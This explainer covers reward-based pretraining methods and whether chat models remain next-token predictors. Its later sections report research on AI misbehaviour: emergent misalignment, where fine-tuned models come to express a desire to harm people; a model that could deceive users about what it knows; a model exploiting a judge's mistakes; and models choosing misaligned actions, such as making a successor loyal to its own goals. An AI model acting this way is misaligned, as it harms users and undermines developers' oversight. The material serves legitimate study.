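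Suppose the text is "A train travels 60 km in 40 minutes. Its average speed is 90 km per hour." In next-token training, the model has to predict "90" directly after "is", without first working out the speed in writing. If it gives "90" a probability of 0.125, the loss is 3 bits. If it could first write that 40 minutes is two thirds of an hour, "90" would be much easier to predict.

### Rewarding a correct token

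Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) call their method Reinforcement Pre-Training, or RPT. The model receives the text up to "is", reasons at length, and then states its prediction:

reward = 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation, 0 otherwise

The prediction can be longer than one token, so "90 km" also gets a reward of 1. A simple text comparison is enough to check it. The procedure samples eight responses at each position and trains on them with GRPO.

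This reward is sparse because a nearly correct prediction gets no reward. Like other rewards for correct answers, it is highest on average when the model always gives its single best guess, whereas log loss is lowest when the model assigns each continuation a probability equal to its true frequency.

"Pre-training" is a loose name for this method. The starting model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had already undergone ordinary pretraining and then was trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The training text was 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, and a smaller model was used to select the positions that were hard to predict.

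At first, reasoning made the predictions much worse. Depending on the prompt, at least one of eight predictions was right at only 8.5% to 19% of positions, so most groups gave GRPO nothing to reinforce. Training fixed this, as the accuracy on three sets of positions shows:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
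| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

RPT scored 3 to 4 points higher than direct prediction, but it used up to thousands of tokens of reasoning for each prediction. Dong and colleagues don't report how well a model predicts after ordinary next-token training on the same mathematics.

The paper makes that comparison on 200 problems with checkable answers. The starting model scored 51.2, the RPT model 56.3, and a model with further next-token training only 10.7. The last score is probably so low because training on short written solutions disrupted the model's tendency to reason at length. That makes it a poor baseline, and RPT's gain of 5.1 points over the starting model is more informative. RPT also raised MMLU-Pro from 68.9 to 71.1 when both models reasoned first. The paper claims a lead of about 22 points on this test over a model with 32 billion parameters, but the scores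 it reports show a lead of 14.6, and the larger model was tested without reasoning.

### Rewarding thoughts that help

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a thought for how much it helps the model predict:

reward = log P(true next token | context, thought) − log P̄(true next token | context)

P̄ is the prediction of a slow-moving copy of the model that doesn't use the thought. With logarithms to base 2, the rewards for two thoughts about the train might be:

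| Thought | Probability of "90" | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (the slow-moving copy) | 0.125 | |
| 40 minutes is two thirds of an hour, so divide 60 by 2/3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Divide 60 by 40 | 0.031 | −2 |

The reward is dense, because every thought gets a graded score and any position in any text can be used to produce one. The reward also needs no checker. The model can't copy the answer into its thought, because it writes the thought without seeing the true next token.

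The reward, averaged over the tokens that might come next, equals how much the thought reduces the cross-entropy loss. RLP therefore has the same goal as next-token prediction, but it leaves out the ordinary next-token loss and trains only on the tokens of the thoughts.

As in GRPO, each thought's reward is compared with those of other thoughts from the same position. If four thoughts earn −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3, training reinforces the last one even though it made the prediction worse. Hatamizadeh and colleagues show that this is still an improvement. In their example, one update raises the average reward from −0.55 to −0.53, because probability moves away from the more harmful thoughts.

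They started from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had finished pretraining but not been through post-training. The table gives average scores on mathematics and science tests after further training on a mixed reasoning dataset:

| Further training | Amount of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.2 |
| Next token, same amount of text | 170 million tokens | 35.0 |
| Next token, about the same computation | 6 billion tokens | 38.0 |
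| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.4 |

Matching the computation cut RLP's lead from 8.4 points to 5.3. The match is rough because the estimate counts each token of a thought once, although RLP both generates that token and trains on it. Still, the remaining lead is the best evidence that reward from text can beat further next-token training. RLP also reached 42.1 using text from web pages, so it doesn't depend on a specially written reasoning dataset.

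The advantage shrinks after post-training. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model after 19.8 trillion of its 20 trillion pretraining tokens. The RLP model scored 61.3, while the model that finished pretraining normally scored 42.8. After the same post-training, they scored 68.1 and 65.3. Much of the early gain may have come from learning to reason before answering, which post-training also teaches. The 2.8-point lead is still notable because the last 200 billion tokens of normal pretraining probably took more computation than RLP.

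Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with RPT on the small Qwen model. RLP averaged 43.4 and RPT 41.7 when both used the same text, and 42.9 and 35.7 when both used the same computation. RLP's developers ran this test, and RPT's developers had applied RPT to a model that could already reason well.

### Rewarding the next sentence

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, reward the prediction of a longer segment, by default a sentence. After the sentence about the train's journey, the model reasons and might then write "So it averages 90 km/h." A second language model acts as the judge:

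reward = 1 if the prediction means the same as the start of the true continuation, 0 otherwise

In some examples the model also receives the sentence after the missing one, as in fill-in-the-blank training. Li and colleagues at first required the prediction to match exactly one sentence. This worked poorly because the model often covered the content of several sentences, so they accepted any correct beginning of the continuation instead.

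A judge can accept different wording, but a model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The reward is also still sparse. "A 150 km trip would take 100 minutes" is a true and sensible continuation, but it would earn nothing because the author wrote something else. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) similarly criticizes reward from text in general, on the grounds that matching one fixed continuation is only a stand-in for sound reasoning. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) gives partial credit without a judge by rewarding similarity between a model's internal representations of the predicted and true continuations.

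Li and colleagues began with base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on instructions so that they could follow the task. The text came from sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, with selected questions and answers added for mathematics. For Qwen3-4B, the method raised MMLU-Pro from 59.7 to 64.8 and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 31.3 to 39.4. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the fine-tuned model scored 20.6, and these are the scores after further training:

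| Further training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Next-sentence reward | 27.2 |
| RLVR | 27.6 |
| Next-sentence reward, then RLVR | 29.9 |

The two kinds of reward seem to produce much of the same improvement, since combining them scores only about 2 points higher than RLVR alone. Li and colleagues do not report results for a model trained on the same text with ordinary next-token prediction, at equal computation or otherwise, so some of the improvement could come from the added text rather than the reward.

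### The cost of thinking before each prediction

In ordinary pretraining, one pass over a text grades every token. All three reward methods have to generate several long responses to grade a single prediction:

| Method | Reward | Checker | Most tokens generated per graded prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPT | Sparse, 0 or 1 | Exact text match | 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 |
| RLP | Dense, any number | None | 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 |
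| Next-sentence reward | Sparse, 0 or 1 | Another language model | 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 |

Spreading the compute over a ten-token sentence still leaves up to about 6,600 generated tokens for each original token, plus the compute needed to run the judge.

In the experiments above, RLP graded one random token per document. Its 170 million tokens of text came from about 100,000 documents, judging by the batch size and number of steps. If the training took as much computation as ordinary training on 6 billion tokens, each graded token used about 60,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Grading every token of a pretraining corpus this way would be infeasible.

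Generating fewer thoughts saves a lot of computation and lowers scores only a little. With 4 thoughts per position instead of 16, RLP's average fell from 42.2 to 41.4, on a slightly different set of scores. Limiting thoughts to 512 tokens lowered the average much more, to 24.7, which is below the 34.0 of the untrained starting model.

### Cross-entropy as a reward

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, show that ordinary next-token training is itself a form of training on reward. They treat each token as a complete response. The average policy-gradient update is then

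sum over tokens a of P(a) × reward(a) × ∇ log P(a)

Suppose the true token a earns a reward of 1/P(a) and every other token earns 0. The only nonzero term in the expected policy gradient is then P(a) × (1/P(a)) × ∇ log P(a), which simplifies to ∇ log P(a), the cross-entropy update.

In the train example, the model would pick "90" one time in eight and earn a reward of 8 each time. With a plain reward of 1, the average update would be an eighth as large. This is why next-token training can quickly teach a model a token it rarely produces, while ordinary reward works slowly when successes are rare.

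The formula also suggests ways to change the objective. Wu and colleagues replace the reward for the true token with

reward = (1/P)^((1 − P)^β)

When β is 0, this is ordinary cross-entropy. A negative β increases the reward and concentrates probability on the true token, which they call precision. A positive β reduces the reward and leaves the distribution flatter, which they call diversity:

| Probability of the true token | Precision (β = −0.25) | Cross-entropy (β = 0) | Diversity (β = 0.5) |
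|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 8.6 | 8 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 1.03 |

They also tried a penalty of 0.1 for every wrong token outside the model's 100 most probable ones.

These experiments used reward during pretraining itself. The models trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens, then on 100 billion more with a larger share of reasoning text, and three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics. The method doesn't generate reasoning during pretraining, so it used practically the same amount of compute as ordinary cross-entropy training.

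Perplexity ended up about the same in every version. At 1 billion parameters, the average test scores after the first stage were also close: 31.4 for precision, 31.6 for cross-entropy and 31.1 for diversity. The larger models differed more after reinforcement learning. The precision setting and the penalty on unlikely tokens generally led to better results. The diversity setting made outputs lose variety early in reinforcement learning and become much shorter.

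More concentrated predictions need not conflict with the idea that pretraining should provide coverage. Coverage means leaving probability on good answers, and a flatter distribution also gives more probability to bad tokens. If a solution has 100 decisive tokens and nothing corrects a mistake, a 1% chance of a bad token each time gives a 37% chance of success, and a 2% chance gives 13%. The precision models also did better when they had 64 attempts at mathematics and coding problems, so concentrating their predictions doesn't seem to have reduced useful variety.

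### How early can reward start?

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR to copies of a 1-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its pretraining. The experiment tests when reward becomes useful. Because the reward came from known answers to mathematics problems, it doesn't test whether ordinary text can supply the reward.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. By 10 billion tokens, RLVR alone worked about as well as the usual supervised fine-tuning followed by RLVR, provided the fine-tuning used one solution per problem. But some runs from early checkpoints failed to improve, and the main results exclude them.

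Reward helped less on harder problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) much more than quadrupling the model's size did. The benefit of reward still depended on what the model had learned to predict.

RLVR applied directly to a base model also raised pass@32, while RLVR after fine-tuning lowered it. Bansal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning, not reward, narrows a model's range of solutions. That may be right for weak early models, but Yue and colleagues saw some of the losses only with far more than 32 attempts. Among methods with one solution per problem, averaging the updates from reward and next-token prediction in the same training step gave the highest pass@32, which suggests that the two objectives can complement each other.

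### Does reward replace prediction?

The methods that generate reasoning change what a model does before it predicts, but none of them replaces next-token prediction. They all start from a model that already predicts text well, and they still take the right answer from the original text. *Diversity or Precision?* changes only how strongly each prediction counts.

Follow-up work hasn't yet shown that the methods scale. *PretrainZero* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2025, later presented at ICML) combines reward on a pretraining corpus with active learning, in which a learner chooses what to study. *LoopRPT* (2026) extends RPT to looped models, which run the same layers several times before writing a token. Its baselines use the same starting model, data and number of training steps. For the smaller model, ordinary next-token training left most scores about the same but raised MATH500 from 20.6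 to 29.4. The GRPO baseline's GSM8K score fell from 78.2 to 4.2, so it isn't a useful comparison. The looped models have at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the largest models trained with RPT or RLP have 14 billion.

Released models also show no clear sign of these methods. NVIDIA, whose researchers led the work on RLP, lists five training stages for its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model: pretraining, further pretraining for multi-token prediction, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and compression. Its description of Nemotron 3 Ultra likewise puts reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning. These descriptions are brief, so a company could use RLP within a stage without naming it.

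## Whether today's models are still next-token predictors

Many people still call chat assistants next-token predictors, despite all the training that follows pretraining. Some use the phrase as a neutral description, while others use it to suggest that the assistants can't really think. They may mean any of four things:

| Possible meaning | Base model | Chat model | Model trained with RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
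| It outputs a probability for every possible next token | True | True | True |
| It learned to predict text in pretraining | True | True, but other training followed | True, but other training followed |
| It computes nothing beyond statistics of which words follow which | False | False | False |
| Its probabilities estimate what real text would say next | True | Partly true | Mostly false |

Saying that a model outputs next-token probabilities implies very little about how it works. By the chain rule, any procedure that writes text one token at a time can be described as a set of next-token probabilities. A pocket calculator fits this description because it gives the correct digit a probability of 1 and every other digit 0, yet it computes its answers rather than guessing them.

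The claim about word statistics is false even for base models. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, but it did so using an internal representation of the board. If we call this statistics too, because the network learned it from patterns in data, we can no longer use the word to infer what a model can't do.

Reward makes the biggest difference to the last row. Suppose that web pages containing "17 × 24 =" continue with 408 in 70% of cases and 398 in the other 30%. A base model with the lowest possible loss gives 408 a probability of 0.7. RLVR rewards only the right answer, so it might raise that probability to 0.99 and leave 0.01 for 398. The model would then answer correctly more often but predict web pages much worse, with an average loss of 2.0 bits instead of 0.88. Its output is still a distribution over tokens, but 0.99 isn't an estimate of how often people write 408.

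### Testing chat models as predictors

If post-training changes what a model's probabilities stand for, a post-trained model should be worse than its base model at predicting people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants judged whether compound words exist in English, and one participant answered that "seaplane" does not. To predict people well, a model has to give such mistakes some probability, but training it to be right does not reward this.

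The researchers measured the loss on each human response for models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The base model had a lower loss than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But the gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving.

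Post-training often makes models more confident, which would raise the loss by itself. But if that were the only change, a model's top choice would match the human response as often as before, and Binz and colleagues found that it didn't. They also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from some of these experiments, and it predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks. So whether further training makes a model a worse predictor of people depends on what the training rewards.

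In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant that the model should solve a probability problem, and tails meant that it should help poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. The model assigned 88% probability to "heads" and 1% to "tails". Across 50 versions of the test, the post-trained model assigned a higher probability to whichever outcome led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

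The coin-flip result counts against the view that a post-trained model is purely a text predictor. But a model that behaves like an assistant in a chat can still behave much like a base model elsewhere. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were a line in a programming notebook's file, instead of writing a poem.

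### Piper and Alexander on "just" predicting

Kelsey Piper (2026), in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, objects to journalists who dismiss chatbots as word-guessing programs. She asked the base version of GPT-2 who was president in 1880, and it continued the question with an invented passage about a president who resigned. Chat models answer such questions because developers have trained them to follow instructions and favour accurate responses. Piper concludes that nearly all the intelligent behaviour people see comes from this later training. As further evidence against that dismissal, she reports that while she was writing the essay, Claude installed GPT-2 on her computer within five minutes and modified a video game for her in another window.

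The GPT-2 example exaggerates the difference, because GPT-2 was both untuned and a weak predictor. A stronger base model can act as a rudimentary assistant if its prompt begins with some sample conversations, and Marks and colleagues cite earlier work that used fourteen. Base models can also solve many of the problems that RLVR-trained models solve, if they get enough attempts. Piper is right that chat models aren't simply text predictors, but she understates what pretraining contributes.

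One reader replied to Piper that all language models remain next-token predictors, because fine-tuning only shifts their probabilities and almost all their information comes from the base model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) offers some support, citing a finding that reinforcement learning changes only 5–30% of a model's parameters. But "only shifts the probabilities" could describe any change in what a model writes, including a change from wrong answers to right ones. The reader is correct about the models' output and history, but we can't judge from either how well the models can reason.

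Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, took up Piper's theme with a different argument. He says calling a model a next-token predictor confuses the process that shaped it with what it does. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person solving a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensations. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but afterwards the child simply adds.

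Alexander's example from AI is a study of how Claude predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model has to count the characters on the current line and compare that count with the line's length. It represents both as positions along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating one curve against another. This is a next-token task, but the calculation is nothing like looking up which words follow which in a table.

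Alexander gives a good answer to the claim that a model can't reason because it learned by prediction, but his argument doesn't show that any particular model does reason. Evolution produced jellyfish as well as humans, and next-token training produced a transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law of gravity. Researchers have to test a model or examine its internals to find out what it has learned.

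The comparison with people also has limits. Alexander calls the analogy with predictive coding close but not exact. An important difference is that a child can change what happens next by asking the teacher a question, while the text in pretraining is fixed. A base model's output is also a prediction, whatever goes on inside the model, because training graded it as one, whereas a person's thoughts are not attempts to reproduce just because evolution selected for reproduction. In Alexander's terms, prediction is the base model's job, but developers have partly given the chat model a different one.

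Pretraining on next-token prediction still influences how models behave after further training, much as evolution still influences how people behave. Even after extensive reinforcement learning, OpenAI's o1 decoded ciphers more accurately when the answer was a likely sentence. Knowing how a model was pretrained therefore helps predict its mistakes, though pretraining doesn't set a limit on its abilities.

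### One model, many characters

A base model predicts text by many authors, so it isn't obvious whose views it expresses. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that the model has no beliefs or goals of its own, though the characters it simulates may. Janus compared the model to a physics engine and the characters to objects that the engine simulates. A base model will continue the start of a flat-earth forum post with flat-earth claims, and the start of an astronomy textbook with astronomy.

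Marks and colleagues extend this idea to chat assistants and credit janus and several others with earlier versions of it. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what the Assistant is like.

This would explain a result called emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people. Suppose that, before the fine-tuning, the model gives a 95% chance that the Assistant is a careful engineer and 5% that it is malicious. A careful engineer would write a certain piece of insecure code with probability 0.01, and a malicious one with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the example raises the chance that the Assistant is malicious to

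(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 72%

A malicious character would also say malicious things about other subjects. If the user had explicitly asked for insecure code, perhaps for a security course, both characters would write it with about the same probability, so the chance of malice would stay at 5%. In experiments, adding such a request to the training prompts prevented the wider misalignment, even though the code was the same.

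Other evidence comes from models' internal features. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment, and the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Marks and colleagues warn that such evidence may be biased, because features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. They also think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning is only Bayesian updating. A small share of features, under 1% in one study, appear only after post-training.

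It is unclear how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to the Assistant. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant, which people often illustrate as a masked monster called a shoggoth. There are also possibilities in between. For example, if developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to simulate a knowledgeable character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020, so that the system deceives the user even though the character isn't lying.

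Reinforcement learning may make the persona account less accurate. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from reward alone, with no human characters to imitate, so large amounts of reward training could produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't belong to any persona. Marks and colleagues say they didn't see the account become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they base this on impression rather than measurement.

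They also describe assistants as astonishingly human-like. This can be consistent with the finding that post-training makes models less human-like, because an assistant may resemble one polite and knowledgeable person and still be bad at predicting the varied people who take part in experiments. Binz and colleagues also gave models details such as a participant's age, nationality and education, and this hardly changed how well even base models predicted that person's responses. That result is harder to reconcile with the simulator view, though those details may just be weak predictors of how someone behaves in a particular experiment.

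### Does pretraining text shape later conduct?

If post-training selects from characters learned in pretraining, changing the pretraining text should change the assistant. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried several ways of discouraging bad text during pretraining, and conditional training usually worked best. An automatic classifier scored every sentence in the data, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence based on its score. The model then trained on the marked text with ordinary next-token prediction. To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" marker.

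Labeling the bad text instead of removing it lets the model learn what an insult looks like without producing one by default. A model trained this way had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained normally. Removing the bad documents also worked well, but it damaged general ability on two of the three tasks.

The models leaked less personal information when the markers were added earlier in training. The leakage score was 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 for only the second half, and 0.0023 for only the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues used models with just 124 million parameters, and the classifier that labelled the training data also scored the results, so the models may partly have learned its quirks.

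Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked a question closer to the persona account: do stories and articles about badly behaved AI make a model behave badly? They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. Some of the models also trained on synthetic documents about AI systems making good or bad choices, which made up about 1% of the text. The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, for example whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. These are the shares of misaligned choices:

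| Pretraining text | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

For a base model, this is roughly what one would expect from next-token prediction, because the model's answer is a prediction of what an AI would do and the added documents provide thousands of examples. Much of the difference survived post-training. After the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained with the aligned documents chose it 9% of the time.

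However, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text, possibly because bad behaviour is easier to train away once a model represents it clearly. Timing also mattered less than in Korbak and colleagues' experiments. A model given the aligned documents only in the last 1% of base-model training made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model given them throughout.

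Tice and colleagues didn't apply RLVR, which is probably the most important gap, since reward could override what a model learned from stories. They also trained each version only once, and their test was a choice between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task. Training on the aligned documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points. Still, both studies suggest that pretraining text affects an assistant's conduct as well as its knowledge. The two methods that worked best both kept ordinary next-token prediction as the loss and changed only the data.

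### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made a more basic criticism in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. In his view, predicting a token isn't a real goal, because the prediction doesn't change anything outside the model. Without a goal, no action is better than another, so the model gets no feedback on what it should do.

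Suppose a model is trained to predict the text of recipes. If it predicts "bake for 40 minutes", the prediction is scored by whether it matches the recipe, even if 40 minutes would burn the cake. A cook who bakes the cake can see whether it burned and improve on the recipe next time.

The persona account suggests that a model that continues text by people with goals will often act towards a goal too, if it does so well, because such text is full of actions that serve those goals. For example, a model trained to predict the moves of strong chess players makes moves that tend to win, although its training never rewarded winning. But such a model only reproduces goals and methods that are already in the text, and its training gives it no feedback when those methods fail.

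RLVR addresses more of the objection. A model that learns from whether the programs it writes pass their tests has a goal and gets feedback on the results of its own actions. Imitation is a practical first step in this training, since without it there would be almost no successes to reward. Sutton's criticism therefore applies fully to base models but only partly to reasoning models. Reasoning models still get most of their feedback from tests that developers chose, and these tests can reward the wrong thing.

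His strongest remaining point is that a deployed model normally doesn't keep what it learns in use. It can respond to an error message or a correction within a conversation, but its parameters stay fixed. This is a consequence of how companies deploy models, and they could in principle continue to train a next-token model as it works. Doing this reliably is difficult, and replacing the pretraining objective wouldn't solve that problem.

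### Dead ends and the results of September 2026

Sutton, and LeCun for his own reasons, have described large language models as a dead end. Two recent results make the broadest version of that claim hard to defend. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

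The other result is closer to what Sutton had in mind. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by acting and watching what happens. Humans can solve all of them. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the games.

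These scores don't show that next-token prediction was responsible for them. OpenAI hasn't published full details of how it built Astra, and systems of this kind typically combine pretraining with reinforcement learning and long written reasoning. Both results are consistent with the view that prediction alone is not enough and reinforcement learning made the difference, but also with the view that reinforcement learning only brought out abilities the model had gained in pretraining. To decide between these views, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model with one training stage removed or replaced, and nobody has published that comparison for a model this capable.

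The software around a model can matter as much as its training. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with different connecting software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the context. The two scores differed by 37 points, though the training objective was the same. The results are also weak evidence about LeCun's main concern, the physical world, since neither benchmark involves a robot or a camera.
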